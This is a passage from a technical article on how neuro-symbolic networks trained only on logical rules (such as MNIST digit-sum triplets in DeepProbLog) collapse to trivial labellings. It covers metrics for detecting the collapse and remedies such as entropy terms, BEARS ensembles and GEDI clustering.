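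The first of these steps is correct if the 55 combinations are equally common in the training data, because 12.7% is then the true share of zeros among the images. But nothing in the loss stops the shift there. The only constant output with zero loss gives 0 all the probability, because any digit $d$ with nonzero probability could come up in all three positions, and $d+d=d$ holds only for 0. The network can reach this solution by adjusting only ten biases, but the correct labelling requires features that distinguish a handwritten 3 from a handwritten 8, which an untrained network has not yet learned.

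### Why the images do not prevent it

The images carry some useful information from the start because large digits mostly appear as sums. A 9 fills twelve places in the 55 combinations, ten of them in third position. Averaged over these places, the probability given the rule is 15.5% for the label 9 and 4.5% for the label 0, so the first gradients on images of a 9 point in the right direction. The same holds, more weakly, for 7 and 8. A network that could already tell these images apart might use this signal to begin separating large digits from small ones.

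The signal does not last if the biases move first. Suppose that 0 has probability $x$ on every image and the other nine digits have $y$ each. The third image can be 0 only if the whole combination is 0 + 0 = 0, so its probability of being 0 given the rule is $x^3/R$. Training lowers the score of 0 on third images as long as this is less than $x$. Working out $R$ gives

$$R = x^3+18\,xy^2+36\,y^3$$

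and $x^3/R$ exceeds $x$ once $x/y$ is greater than $1+\sqrt5$, or about 3.2. At that point 0 has a probability of 26%. Beyond it, training raises the score of 0 in all three positions, including on images of a 9. This makes collapse the easy route, though it does not prove that every run must take it.

Once the network is near the end of that route, training does not bring it back. When the network gives 0 a probability of 0.99 on every image, the probability of 0 given the rule is 0.99999. The gradient still pushes the score of 0 up, but its size is only 0.01, and it shrinks to zero as both probabilities approach 1. Correcting one image alone increases the loss. If the network reads only the 8 in 3 + 5 = 8 correctly, its output is 0 + 0 = 8, which breaks the rule. Moving all three images together from 0 to their true digits means passing through the half-and-half network of the previous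 section, whose loss is 1.39.

There is no such route in the sum-label task. A network with a constant output predicts the same distribution of sums for every pair of images, and its loss is lowest when this distribution matches the real one. When all 100 digit pairs are equally common, the even output already matches it exactly, with a loss of 2.79. The average gradient on the biases is zero at that point, so the network can improve only by telling images apart.

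Addition modulo 10 is an intermediate case. All zeros satisfy the rule, but each digit occurs equally often in every position across the 100 satisfying combinations, so a uniform output has no gradient towards 0 or any other digit. A rule can therefore allow a collapse without training moving towards it from the start, and the equations in the previous section cover only one of these two properties.

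### Experiments on the path of training

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires ran the closest published test. They represented a traffic light with two MNIST images, one for red and one for green, in which a handwritten 1 meant the light was on and a 0 meant it was off. The rule was that at most one light could be on. A separate network classified each light, and the training set had 3,200 examples. When trained only on examples that obey the rule, the networks learned to classify both lights as off for every input, even for test images in which both were on. When the training set also contained examples that break the rule, labelled as such, the networks learned to classify all four combinations correctly.

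The gradient formula accounts for the collapse. If the networks give "on" the probabilities $p_r$ for red and $p_g$ for green, the probability that red is on given the rule is

$$\frac{p_r(1-p_g)}{1-p_r\,p_g}$$

which is never greater than $p_r$. At an even start it is 1/3 instead of 1/2. So no example, at any stage of training, raises the score for "on". The triplet task at least begins with some gradients in the right direction, whereas here there are none.

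In a second version of the same experiment, a single network received both images and assigned probabilities to the four configurations with one softmax. For every input that obeyed the rule, most of the probability went to the same one of the three permitted configurations, even though the training data now included violations. Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, had proved that this happens in a simple network. When several answers are acceptable and the loss is the negative logarithm of their total probability $P$, gradient descent raises the score of an acceptable answer with probability $p_m$ in proportion to $p_m(1-P)/P$. The most probable acceptable answer therefore gets the largest increase, and its probability approaches 1 unless several acceptable answers tie for the highest starting probability.

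Their proof covers one example and a network with a single layer before the softmax. They studied deeper networks in simulations. In one, the same input came with two sets of acceptable answers, {A, B} and {A, C}, so only A satisfied both. The researchers started the network with most of its probability on B and C. Training missed A in 6 of 30 trials when there were 10 possible answers, and in all 10 trials when there were 100.

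In this kind of winner-take-all competition, the winner depends on the random starting weights. On the triplets, however, the winner is predictable because the competition is between individual digits rather than the 55 whole combinations. Each digit gains probability from every combination that contains it, and 0 gains the most. Manhaeve and colleagues report that, without an added term, their network "quickly learns to predict 0 for all digits". They also found that the entropy term they added to prevent this is needed only at the start of training and can be dropped once the network is good enough. Both observations are consistent with a collapse that is determined early in training.

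The calculation also clarifies how a network can trivially satisfy a rule "if P then Q" by always reporting P as false, as Takemura and Inoue describe. If the network initially gives P and Q a probability of 1/2 each, the probability of P given the rule is 1/3 and that of Q is 2/3, so training lowers the network's probability for P and raises its probability for Q. As the probability of P approaches 0, the probability of Q given the rule approaches whatever the network already predicts for Q. The gradient on Q then vanishes and the network stops learning about Q, because the rule is satisfied whether Q is true or false.

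### Measures that hide a collapse

Measuring how often a network's digits satisfy the rule can favour a collapsed network over a good one. A network that outputs only zeros scores 100%, because 0 + 0 = 0. A classifier that reads 98% of digits correctly gets all three right in only 0.98³, or 94%, of triplets, and its score is close to that because its errors rarely cancel out. Testing on held-out triplets does not help, because the all-zero network satisfies the rule on new images too, and the loss also favours the collapsed network.

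The network's confidence is also misleading, because a collapsed network can give 0 a probability of 99% on every image. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) reports the same overconfidence on the sum-label task. On the small MNIST-Half task, DeepProbLog predicted at least 90% of the sums correctly but only about 43% of the digits. Its calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, was 0.02 on the sums and 0.69 on the digits. Networks trained with the semantic loss and with Logic Tensor Networks did no better on the digits.

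### Signs that need no labels

The simplest useful check is a histogram of the digits the network reports over a few thousand images. Collapse to zero shows up as a single bar. For a correct network on triplet data, the histogram should slope from 12.7% zeros down to 7.3% nines if the 55 combinations are equally common.

One number can summarise the histogram. Average the network's ten probabilities over many images and take the entropy of that average, using logarithms to base 10 so that an even spread scores 1. An all-zero network scores 0 and a correct one scores 0.99 on the triplets. Two precautions apply:

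- An untrained network that gives every digit 10% on every image also scores 1. The entropy of the individual outputs tells the two apart, because it is near 0 for a trained network and near 1 for an undecided one.
- The average should cover several hundred images at least. Manhaeve and colleagues trained on two triplets at a time, and six images cannot show ten digits, however good the network is.

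The entropy is also rather insensitive to partial collapse. If a network merges 3 and 8 on a balanced set of images and classifies every other digit correctly, the entropy falls only from 1 to 0.94. The histogram shows the fault clearly, with one empty bar and one of double height.

Another check that needs no labels is to shuffle the third images among the examples, so that most triplets break the rule. If all combinations are equally common, about 13% of the shuffled triplets will still satisfy it by chance. A correct network's predictions should therefore form valid sums in about 13% of cases, while a network that labels every image zero will produce valid sums in all of them. This check is inferred from the structure of the triplets, and no published trial of it is cited here.

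### Signs that need labels

A small labelled test set quickly shows whether a network has collapsed. On a set with one image of each digit, a network that labels every image as zero gets one out of ten right. An untrained network also scores about 0.10, so that accuracy alone does not prove collapse, but together with a loss near zero it shows that the network has learned a wrong labelling.

A confusion matrix gives more detail. It has a row for each true digit and a column for each reported digit, and each cell holds the share of images with that combination. If the network reports every digit as zero, only the zero column is filled. If it merges two digits, images of both are counted in the same column, and if it swaps them, images of each are counted in the other's column.

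Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, the paper that introduced rsbench, turn the matrix into a collapse score:

$$\mathrm{Cls}=1-\frac{p}{m}$$

Here $p$ is the number of columns with at least one entry, and $m$ is the size of the matrix, which is the number of different digits that occur as true or reported values. A network that reports zero for every image scores 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 on ten digits, the highest possible score with ten classes. Since $p$ is the number of different digits reported, labels are needed only to find $m$. Someone who knows that all ten digits occur in the data can therefore compute the score without labelling any images.

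Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how well the network's groups of images match the true digits, whatever names the groups have. A common version is

$$\mathrm{NMI}=\frac{2\,I(T;C)}{H(T)+H(C)}$$

where $T$ is the true digit, $C$ is the reported one, $H$ is entropy, and $I(T;C)$ is the amount by which knowing $C$ reduces the uncertainty about $T$. All-zero scores 0, because its output carries no information about the image.

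Addition modulo 10 shows how these measures come apart. Multiplying every digit by a constant $k$, modulo 10, satisfies that rule perfectly for any $k$. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, the scores would be as follows:

| $k$ | Different digits reported | Entropy of average output | Collapse score | Accuracy | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all-zero) | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 |
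| 5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1 (correct) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Needs digit labels? | no | no | only for $m$ | yes | yes |

The labellings for $k=2$ and $k=6$ sort the images into the same five groups and differ only in the names, yet one has five times the accuracy of the other. With $k=3$, the groups are perfect but the names are mostly wrong. High NMI with low accuracy indicates this problem, and one labelled image per group is enough to correct the names. When both are low, the network has lost the distinctions between classes, and renaming the groups can't restore them. On the triplet task, *GEDI* (2022), which adds self-supervised clustering to the rule, also reports an NMI higher than the accuracy.

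None of the label-free columns can separate $k=3$ from $k=1$. In their overview of reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues similarly point out that a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 has a collapse score of zero. Another weakness of the score is that its formula counts a column as used even if it contains only one image. A network that reported 0 for 9,991 of 10,000 images and each other digit once would have a collapse score of 0, although the entropy of its average output would be about 0.004.

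Bortolotti and colleagues measured the collapse score on several tasks, with ten runs of each model. On MNIST-EvenOdd, which has 16 digit pairs, DeepProbLog had a collapse score of 0.61, which corresponds to using about four of the ten digits. Its F1 score was 0.94 on the sums and 0.06 on the digits. Mergers are likely on this task because 34 of its 35 wrong labellings merge digits. On Kand-Logic, a task about the shapes and colours of geometric figures, Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse score of 0.00, which means they used every symbol, but they often used symbols for the wrong shape or colour, and their F1 score on shapes and colours was only 0.35.

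The scores are less reliable for networks that do not output symbols. For those, Bortolotti and colleagues trained small linear classifiers on the networks' internal activations to find out which digits or objects they represent. They warn that this can make a collapse look worse than it is, because a network may encode a distinction in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

### Partial collapse in a card game

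Manhaeve and colleagues found both mergers and swaps in repeated runs of a single experiment, which used a simplified poker game. Two players hold two cards each and share one community card. The only ranks are jack, queen, king and ace, and suits don't count. Each training example contains images of the players' four cards and the probability of a win, a loss or a draw, but usually doesn't reveal the community card. DeepProbLog had to learn from 500 such examples to recognise the ranks and to estimate how often each rank turns up as the community card. The researchers revealed the community card in 10% of the examples to make training more reliable.

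Six of the ten runs succeeded. In these, the network recognised every card, and the estimated frequencies of the four ranks were within half a percentage point of the true values of 20%, 40%, 15% and 25%. In the four failed runs, the network either permuted ranks, for instance reading queens as aces and aces as queens, or merged them, reading both queens and kings as kings. Manhaeve and colleagues list an entropy term with a weight of 0.5 among the settings for this experiment, so these failures occurred even with some protection against collapse.

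The two faults would give different results on the measures above. If the four ranks were equally common, merging queens with kings would give a collapse score of 0.25, an accuracy of 0.75 and a histogram without queens. Swapping queens with aces would leave the collapse score at 0 and the NMI at 1, but lower the accuracy to 0.5. Without labels, the histogram would show the merger easily but would not change under the swap.

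Running the experiment ten times helped reveal the problem, because someone who had trained a single network would have had a 60% chance of missing it.

### Disagreement between trained networks

Repeated runs can serve as a test when no labels are available. Marconato and colleagues describe the procedure: train several networks until each predicts the final labels well, then check whether they report the same symbols for the same images. If a task has no shortcuts, all networks that fit it perfectly must agree, so disagreement between such networks proves that shortcuts exist. One can measure it by averaging the outputs $p_j$ of $r$ networks on an image and taking the entropy of the average,

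$$H\Big(\frac1r\sum_{j=1}^{r}p_j(C\mid x)\Big).$$

The entropy is 0 if the two networks are certain of the same digit and 1 bit if they are certain of different digits.

Manhaeve and colleagues trained two networks on images that each showed two different coins, labelled only by whether the coins showed the same side. Nothing in the data fixes which side is called heads or which network handles which coin, so there are four equally good solutions. Over 100 runs without further labels, 56 found no solution, 11 found the intended one and 33 found one of the other three. Comparing a few of the 44 runs that found a solution would have exposed the ambiguity.

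Agreement between independent runs is much weaker evidence. On the triplets, the early gradients favour 0 whatever the starting weights, so ten runs may well collapse in the same way and agree on every image. Comparing runs is least likely to detect this kind of collapse, which is the easiest to see in a histogram, so the two checks are best used together.

Even on tasks with many shortcuts, networks trained independently may not differ enough. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues therefore designed BEARS, a method that trains the members of an ensemble one after another and rewards each for differing from the rest. Member $t$ maximises

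$$\log p_t(y\mid x)\;+\;\gamma_1\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t(C\mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac1t\sum_{j=1}^{t}p_j(C\mid x)\Big)\;+\;\gamma_2\,H\big(p_t(C\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the usual log probability of the correct label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is large when the new member's predictions for the images differ from the ensemble's average. The last term rewards uncertainty in the individual outputs, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are adjustable weights. The finished system averages its members' predictions. Members that fit the data must agree on the symbols the data determine, so the average stays confident for those symbols and becomes uncertain for the others, where the members diverge.

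On MNIST-Half, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error on the digits from 0.69 to 0.37. A standard deep ensemble, which also encourages its members to differ but ignores the rule when doing so, reduced it only to 0.64. The average BEARS output was uncertain about every digit except 0, which Marconato and colleagues say is the only digit these data identify. On sums absent from the training data, BEARS reduced the calibration error on the digits from 0.87 to 0.38. On the training task, the calibration error for the sums rose slightly, from 0.02 to 0.09. On the BDD-OIA driving images, calibration error fell less, from 0.84 to 0.58.

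BEARS shows where labels would be most useful, though it does not correct the symbols itself. In an experiment on Kandinsky patterns, the researchers requested labels for the objects about which the system was least certain. With BEARS, the system exceeded 90% accuracy on shapes and colours after 50 requests. Plain DeepProbLog levelled off at around 75%, no better than with randomly chosen objects, because its uncertainty bore little relation to its mistakes. Training time for BEARS grows in proportion to the number of ensemble members, but five to ten were enough in these experiments.

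The published tests of BEARS used tasks in which the final labels vary from example to example. The triplet task would be an unusual case because a network that treats equal digits alike has only two labellings with zero loss. If the first member collapsed to all-zero, a second member could differ from it and still satisfy the rule only by reading the digits correctly. It is unclear whether training would find that solution, since the second member would start with the same gradients towards 0, and only the added KL term would oppose them.

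## Adding an entropy term on the average prediction

The entropy of a network's average output reveals a total collapse and can be computed without labels. It can also be used in the loss, in a term that penalises the network whenever its average output over a batch is concentrated on a few digits. The all-zero labelling then no longer has a loss of zero.

### Earlier terms against constant outputs

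The idea is older than DeepProbLog. Stewart and Ermon (2016), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, trained image networks on physical and logical constraints and used labels only to evaluate them. Their first network estimated the height of a thrown object in each frame of a video. Gravity fixes the curvature of the path, so the heights in five successive frames must lie on a parabola of known shape. A constant output breaks that rule, and the network needed no other objective to avoid collapse. Its heights had a correlation of 90.1% with hand measurements, against 94.5% for a network trained on labels.

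The second network had to locate a person walking across the frame, under the rule that the person moves at constant speed. A constant output satisfies this rule because its speed is always zero, and without a safeguard the network always converged to it. Stewart and Ermon added a reward for a large standard deviation across the frames. The network could have increased that reward without limit by scaling up its outputs, so they also added a penalty for positions outside the range from 0 to 10. With both terms, the correlation was 95.4% after rescaling the predictions for each walk.

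Their third task used a logical rule. The images showed up to four video-game characters, and Mario appeared whenever Peach did. One network had to detect Peach and another Mario, given only the rule "if Peach, then Mario". Reporting both characters in every image satisfies it. This time there were three added terms:

- a penalty if the answer changes when the image is reflected, so that the networks respond to which characters are present and not to where they stand;
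- a reward for a large standard deviation across a batch of 16 images;
- a term meant to spread the predictions over the three permitted combinations, which the text describes as encouraging high entropy.

Removing any one of the three terms made learning fail. (The printed formula for the third term probably contains a sign error. Its constants cancel, and the remainder is zero for a confident constant output.) Even with all three terms, a wrong solution remained, in which the networks confuse "Mario alone" with "neither character". Stewart and Ermon ruled it out by designing each network to base its answer on one small region of the image.

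### DeepProbLog's triplet experiment

Manhaeve and colleagues used a single added term on the triplets, which they call infoloss. For a batch of $N$ images and $n$ classes it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} = 1 - H_n\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(\cdot\mid x_i)\Big)$$

where $H_n$ is the entropy with logarithms to base $n$, here 10. The term is 0 if the average output is even and 1 if it is entirely on one digit. They multiplied it by a weight $\lambda$ and added it to the rule loss.

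The training set had 16,000 triplets, with 2,000 more for validation and 3,000 for testing. The classifier was a small network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, and each training step used two triplets. With a weight of 2, the network still converged on the trivial solution. With a weight of 4, it sometimes found the correct solution and sometimes a wrong one, but Manhaeve and colleagues give no success rate. With a weight of 8, it consistently found the correct solution. These details come from the 2019 preprint, later published in a journal as *Neural probabilistic logic programming in DeepProbLog* (2021).

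### Why a weight of 2 is too small

A first explanation comes from comparing the total loss of two networks. An untrained network with even outputs has a rule loss of 2.90 and an infoloss of 0. An all-zero network has a rule loss of 0 and an infoloss of 1, so its total loss equals the infoloss weight. Going from even outputs to all zeros therefore lowers the total from 2.90 to 2 when the weight is 2, but raises it to 4 or 8 when the weight is 4 or 8.

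This comparison leaves out what happens in between. Suppose again that the network gives the same output for every image, with some probability on 0 and the rest shared equally among the other nine digits. The totals are then as follows:

| Probability of 0 | Rule loss | Total, weight 2 | Total, weight 4 | Total, weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (even) | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 30% | 2.57 | 2.70 | 2.84 | 3.10 |
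| 50% | 1.84 | 2.28 | 2.73 | 3.61 |
| 70% | 1.03 | 1.92 | 2.82 | 4.61 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 1.84 | 3.37 | 6.42 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

With a weight of 2, the total keeps falling until about 85%. With a weight of 8, it stops falling at about 13%, well below the 26% at which the rule begins to favour 0 even on third images, so the network stays where the images still provide a useful signal.

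A weight of 4 is close to the borderline. The total is lowest when the probability of 0 is about 55%, which makes 0 the most probable digit for every image and leaves accuracy at 0.10. But the total changes little on the way there. If the other nine probabilities can also decrease from digit 1 to digit 9, the total rises by only about 0.01 on the way from a nearly even output to the half-collapsed one. Random variation between batches could easily determine which of the two a run reaches, which would explain why Manhaeve and colleagues saw both outcomes.

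No published experiment has tested this explanation. It assumes that the rule loss is an average over the triplets in a batch. If the code added the two triplets' losses instead, each weight would act like one half as large, and the consistent success at a weight of 8 would be harder to explain.

The correct labelling has a lower total loss than the all-zero labelling at any positive weight, because both have a rule loss of zero and the correct one has an infoloss of only 0.007 over a large batch. A weight of 2 fails because the easy way to reduce the loss from an untrained network still leads towards the all-zero labelling, even though that labelling is not the best solution.

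### The average output and the individual outputs

A penalty on the entropy of each prediction would have the opposite effect. Such penalties are common when few examples are labelled and many are not, because they favour confident predictions and so place the boundaries between classes where there are few examples. Neuro-symbolic entropy regularization applies this idea to the combinations that satisfy a rule, favouring a network that assigns high probability to one of them. At the start of training on the triplets, the 55 satisfying combinations are equally probable. A network can reduce the entropy among them to zero by classifying the digits correctly, but also by predicting 0 + 0 = 0 for every triplet.

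Infoloss has the reverse weakness, because a network that gives every digit 10% on every image has a perfect score. Some clustering objectives combine the two quantities:

$$I = H\Big(\frac1N\sum_i p_i\Big)-\frac1N\sum_i H(p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the output for image $i$. This is the mutual information between the image and the reported digit, estimated on the batch. It is high only if the individual outputs are confident and the average is spread out. With logarithms to base 10, an all-zero network scores 0 − 0 = 0, an undecided network 1 − 1 = 0, and a correct network about 0.99. Stewart and Ermon's standard deviation does similar work, since it is zero for any output that ignores the image, including an undecided one.

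*Unifying Self-Supervised Clustering and Energy-Based Models* (Sansone and Manhaeve, 2024) uses a closely related pair of terms. The first is the cross-entropy between the predictions for an image and for an altered copy of it, which is lowest when the two predictions agree and are confident. The second compares the average prediction with a chosen prior, the share of images expected in each class. Within GEDI, this second term serves the same purpose as infoloss.

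On the triplets, the rule loss reaches zero only if the network is certain about every image, so it already requires the confidence that infoloss does not. Together, the two losses rule out both the undecided network and the all-zero one, which may be why DeepProbLog needed no further term.

### Batch size and when to remove the term

Two triplets contain six images, so confident predictions can cover at most six digits, and the entropy of their average is at most $\log_{10}6$, or 0.78. In practice it is lower, because digits repeat. If the 55 combinations are equally common, a network that classifies every image correctly has an average entropy of 0.61 over two random triplets. Its infoloss is therefore 0.39, or 3.1 with a weight of 8, which is more than an untrained network's total loss of 2.90.

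A correct network can reduce this penalty by becoming less certain. For example, a batch might contain the triplets 3 + 5 = 8 and 2 + 4 = 6, whose six digits are all different. At a weight of 8, a fully confident correct network has a total loss of 1.77. If it gives each true digit a probability of 80% and spreads the rest evenly, the rule loss rises to 0.65 but the weighted infoloss falls to 0.86, for a total of 1.51. Manhaeve and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends only on the most probable digit, so their results would not show this drop in confidence. The drop would matter to anyone who used the probabilities, for instance to decide which images a person should check.

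Larger batches mostly solve the problem. With 32 triplets, a perfect network's average entropy is about 0.97, so a weight of 8 penalizes it by only about 0.23. Larger batches still protect against collapse just as well, because a network that gives every image the same output has the same average output at any batch size.

The other remedy is to remove the entropy term once the network is good enough, as Manhaeve and colleagues advise, though they give no threshold. This advice makes sense because the rule loss rises on the way from the correct labelling to all zeros, so once the network reads the digits well, the rule alone keeps it at the correct labelling.

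Removing the term too early is riskier. If the network still gives nearly the same output for every image, the rule's gradient will again push that output towards 0. A reasonable test is to wait until the rule probability is high and the average output over several hundred images is still well spread. No cited experiment has tried this test, but it follows from the arithmetic, because a network that ignores the images cannot meet both conditions. An even output has a rule probability of only 0.055, and putting half the probability on 0 raises it to 0.16 but already lowers the entropy to 0.78.

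### Classes that are not equally common

Infoloss is lowest when all classes are equally common in the network's output. The true shares in the triplets are nearly equal, ranging from 12.7% for 0 to 7.3% for 9. With a weight of 8 and a large batch, the mismatch adds 0.05 to the loss of a correct network.

Even when classes are uneven, the correct labelling has a lower infoloss over a large batch than any labelling that merges digits. This is because, when a labelling describes the network's behaviour, merging two digits that both occur always lowers the entropy of the output, however rare one of them is. The risk with uneven classes comes from behaviour that no labelling can describe, such as a network becoming unsure or spreading the images of a common class over several labels.

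The argument also fails when a network reads several symbols from one image and the term treats each symbol separately. Suppose the car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians sees a red light in 10% of frames and has to stop in 50%. A correct network reports a red light in 10% of frames, so the symbol has an entropy of 0.47 bits and an infoloss of 0.53. A network that reports a red light whenever the car must stop, including for pedestrians, also gets every decision right, but its infoloss for the symbol is 0. The added term therefore favours the reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues (2023) warn of this kind of conflict, because the term reaches zero only when every symbol's values are equally common.

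Someone who knows the true shares can use them as the target. Infoloss has no place for them, but the cross-entropy form does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = -\sum_{d}\pi_d\,\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_i p(d\mid x_i)\Big)$$

where $\pi_d$ is the expected share of digit $d$. Sansone and Manhaeve's 2024 objective has a term of this form, for which they suggest a uniform prior.

### Entropy or cross-entropy

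The cross-entropy form differs most from infoloss near a full collapse. Suppose a network gives 0 the same high probability on every image and divides the rest equally. The table shows how strongly each term pushes down the bias for 0 at a weight of 1, and how strongly the rule pushes it up.

| Probability of 0 | Infoloss | Cross-entropy to a uniform prior | Rule loss (opposite direction) |
|---|---|---|---|
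| 99% | 0.029 | 0.89 | 0.030 |
| 99.99% | 0.0005 | 0.90 | 0.0003 |

The gradient of infoloss vanishes as the collapse becomes complete, so a network that has collapsed almost entirely recovers very slowly. The gradient of the cross-entropy approaches 0.9, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of any expected digit approaches zero.

This makes the cross-entropy better at undoing a collapse, but its weight still matters. With a weight of 1, the constant output with the lowest total loss gives the digit 0 a probability of about 76%, so 0 would remain the most probable digit on every image. Neither term contains information about which images show which digits. From a collapsed state, both terms raise the scores of the other nine digits in the same way on every image. This moves the output back towards even probabilities, and the network must then learn the digits from the rule.

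Cross-entropy is also less suited to small batches. A batch of six images is missing at least four digits, and a correct, confident network gives those digits almost no probability. The infoloss penalty for this is at most the weight, but the cross-entropy can become arbitrarily large. With 32 triplets, by contrast, the digit 9 is missing from only about 0.2% of batches.

### Wrong labellings that use every digit

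Addition modulo 10 shows the limit of any term that depends only on how common each label is. Infoloss excludes the labellings that merge digits, but the four permutations all have the same loss because every digit is equally common. A known prior would help only if the digits were not equally common. If the data contained many more 1s than 3s, the labelling that maps every 1 to 3 would predict too many 3s.

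Manhaeve and colleagues' coin experiment had the same ambiguity, and most of the successful runs found an unintended solution even though the loss included infoloss with a weight of 0.25. If the coins are fair, each network predicts heads and tails about equally often in all four solutions, so infoloss does not favor any of them.

Results on MNIST-EvenOdd, the task with only 16 digit pairs, fit this pattern. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues added the entropy term to three systems and measured F1 scores out of 100:

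| System | Sums, without the term | Sums, with it | Digits, without the term | Digits, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 98.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 99.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 81.9 | 0.3 | 53.9 |

With the entropy term, DeepProbLog predicted the sums much better but still misclassified nearly every digit. This would be consistent with a move from a labelling that merges digits to the task's single wrong permutation, though the scores alone cannot confirm it. With the term, Logic Tensor Networks learned about half the digits but got many more sums wrong than before.

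The term was far more useful when combined with labels for some of the digits. For DeepProbLog, the digit score was 0.1 with those labels alone and 88.0 with both labels and entropy. For Logic Tensor Networks, the combination raised it from 0.2 to 98.6. With the semantic loss, the combination reached only 41.5, against 21.5 with labels alone. The combination plausibly helps because the term discourages the network from merging digits, and the labels then determine which digit each output stands for.

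The same paper tested the term on the driving task BDD-OIA, whose 21 symbols are yes-or-no facts such as whether the road is clear. Adding the entropy term to DeepProbLog raised the F1 score on the symbols from 39.4 to 48.1, and on the actions from 71.4 to 72.1. The standard deviation of the symbol score across runs also fell from 6.2 to 0.3. But training on labels for the symbols gave a symbol score of 60.5, so the term closed less than half of the gap. For some actions, the network still predicted the same combination of symbols whatever the image showed.

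The term measures the entropy of each of the 21 symbols separately, which may partly explain why such mergers remain. If a network always gives two symbols the same value, and each is true half the time, both have the highest possible entropy even though the network uses only two of the four combinations of values.

Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview says that entropy maximisation is easy to implement and takes little compute, but that it has not been formally shown to reduce the number of reasoning shortcuts. The overview reports that it does not prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA and lists it as untested on the other tasks compared, including the family of digit-sum tasks, although the MNIST-EvenOdd results above belong to that family. The argument about merging gives a limited guarantee that, for tables with one entry per digit, no labelling that merges digits can match the correct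 one over a large batch. This guarantee does not extend to tasks like BDD-OIA, where one network reads many symbols from the same image.

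## Adding self-supervised clustering and a generative model

An entropy term on the average output makes a network use all ten digits, but does not indicate which images belong together. Self-supervised learning can provide that information without labels. A handwritten 3 is still a 3 after a small shift or a little noise, so a network should give an image and its altered copy the same output. If it must also use its ten outputs about equally often, it has to sort the images into ten clusters of similar images.

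Clustering does not identify which digit each cluster represents. Ten digits can be assigned to ten clusters in 3,628,800 ways, but if each cluster contains the images of exactly one digit, only one assignment satisfies the rule on all the triplets. In principle, then, a model can learn the clusters from the images and use the rule to match them to digits. GEDI, short for "generative and discriminative", is the main attempt to use this idea to prevent collapse. Sansone and Manhaeve tested two quite different forms of it on the triplet task.

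The choice of alterations brings in some outside knowledge. Sansone and Manhaeve altered the digit images with random crops, colour changes and noise. They also mirrored the photographs in other data sets, since a cat is still recognisable when mirrored, but they didn't mirror the digits, because a reversed 3 is no longer a 3. Turning images upside down would be worse, because it would train the network to treat a 6 and a 9 as the same digit.

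### Three kinds of self-supervised learning

Contrastive learning compares images with one another. The network computes a list of features $g(x)$ for each image, and the loss for image $x_i$ with altered copy $x_i'$ is typically

$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(g(x_i),\,g(x_i'))/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{\mathrm{sim}(g(x_i),\,g(x_k'))/\tau}}$$

where sim measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar features. This amounts to a classification task with $n$ classes, one per image, in which the network must pick out the copy that came from $x_i$. If all images have the same features, the network can only guess, and the loss is $\log n$.

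A drawback of this loss is that it also pushes apart the features of images that show the same digit. In a batch of 60, about six of the other 59 images show the same digit as $x_i$. More importantly, the loss applies to the features, not to the reported digits. A network could have excellent features and a last layer whose biases make it report 0 for every image, and it would still have a rule loss of almost zero and a low contrastive loss. Adding a contrastive term therefore does not exclude the all-zero labelling, although better features might make training less likely to end there.

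Negative-free methods, such as Barlow Twins, train the network without comparing different images. The training makes the features of an image and its copy similar, and keeps different features uncorrelated across the batch. These methods leave the last layer free in the same way.

Cluster-based methods are the most relevant here because they apply to the outputs themselves. SwAV, a widely used example, computes cluster assignments for the altered copies and adjusts them with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm until every cluster has an equal share. It then trains the network to predict the adjusted assignments from the original images.

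Good features do not guarantee good clusters. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Sansone and Manhaeve used labels to train a linear classifier on each network's features. Its accuracy was 0.75 with Barlow Twins and 0.54 with GEDI. But GEDI's clusters matched the true digits slightly better, with an NMI of 0.25 against 0.20.

### The terms of GEDI

The 2025 version of GEDI has three terms, two of which the previous section introduced. The invariance term compares the outputs for an image and for its altered copy:

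$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d=0}^{9}p(d\mid x_i')\,\log p(d\mid x_i)$$

It is zero for a network that reports 0 with certainty for every image.

The prior term is the cross-entropy form of the entropy term from the previous section. With ten equally common classes, its lowest value is $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

The generative term makes the same network a model of what the images look like. Let $s_d(x)$ be the score for digit $d$ before softmax. The model assigns image $x$ the probability density

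$$p_\Theta(x)=\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{d=0}^{9}e^{s_d(x)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the integral of the sum over all possible images. Adding 5 to all ten scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but multiplies the sum by about 148. The classifier ignores this overall level, so the generative model can use it to represent how typical an image is. A model of this form is an energy-based model, and the energy is the negative logarithm of the sum.

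Training should raise the density of real images, but nobody can compute $\Gamma$ for images with hundreds of pixels. The gradient of the average log density avoids the problem:

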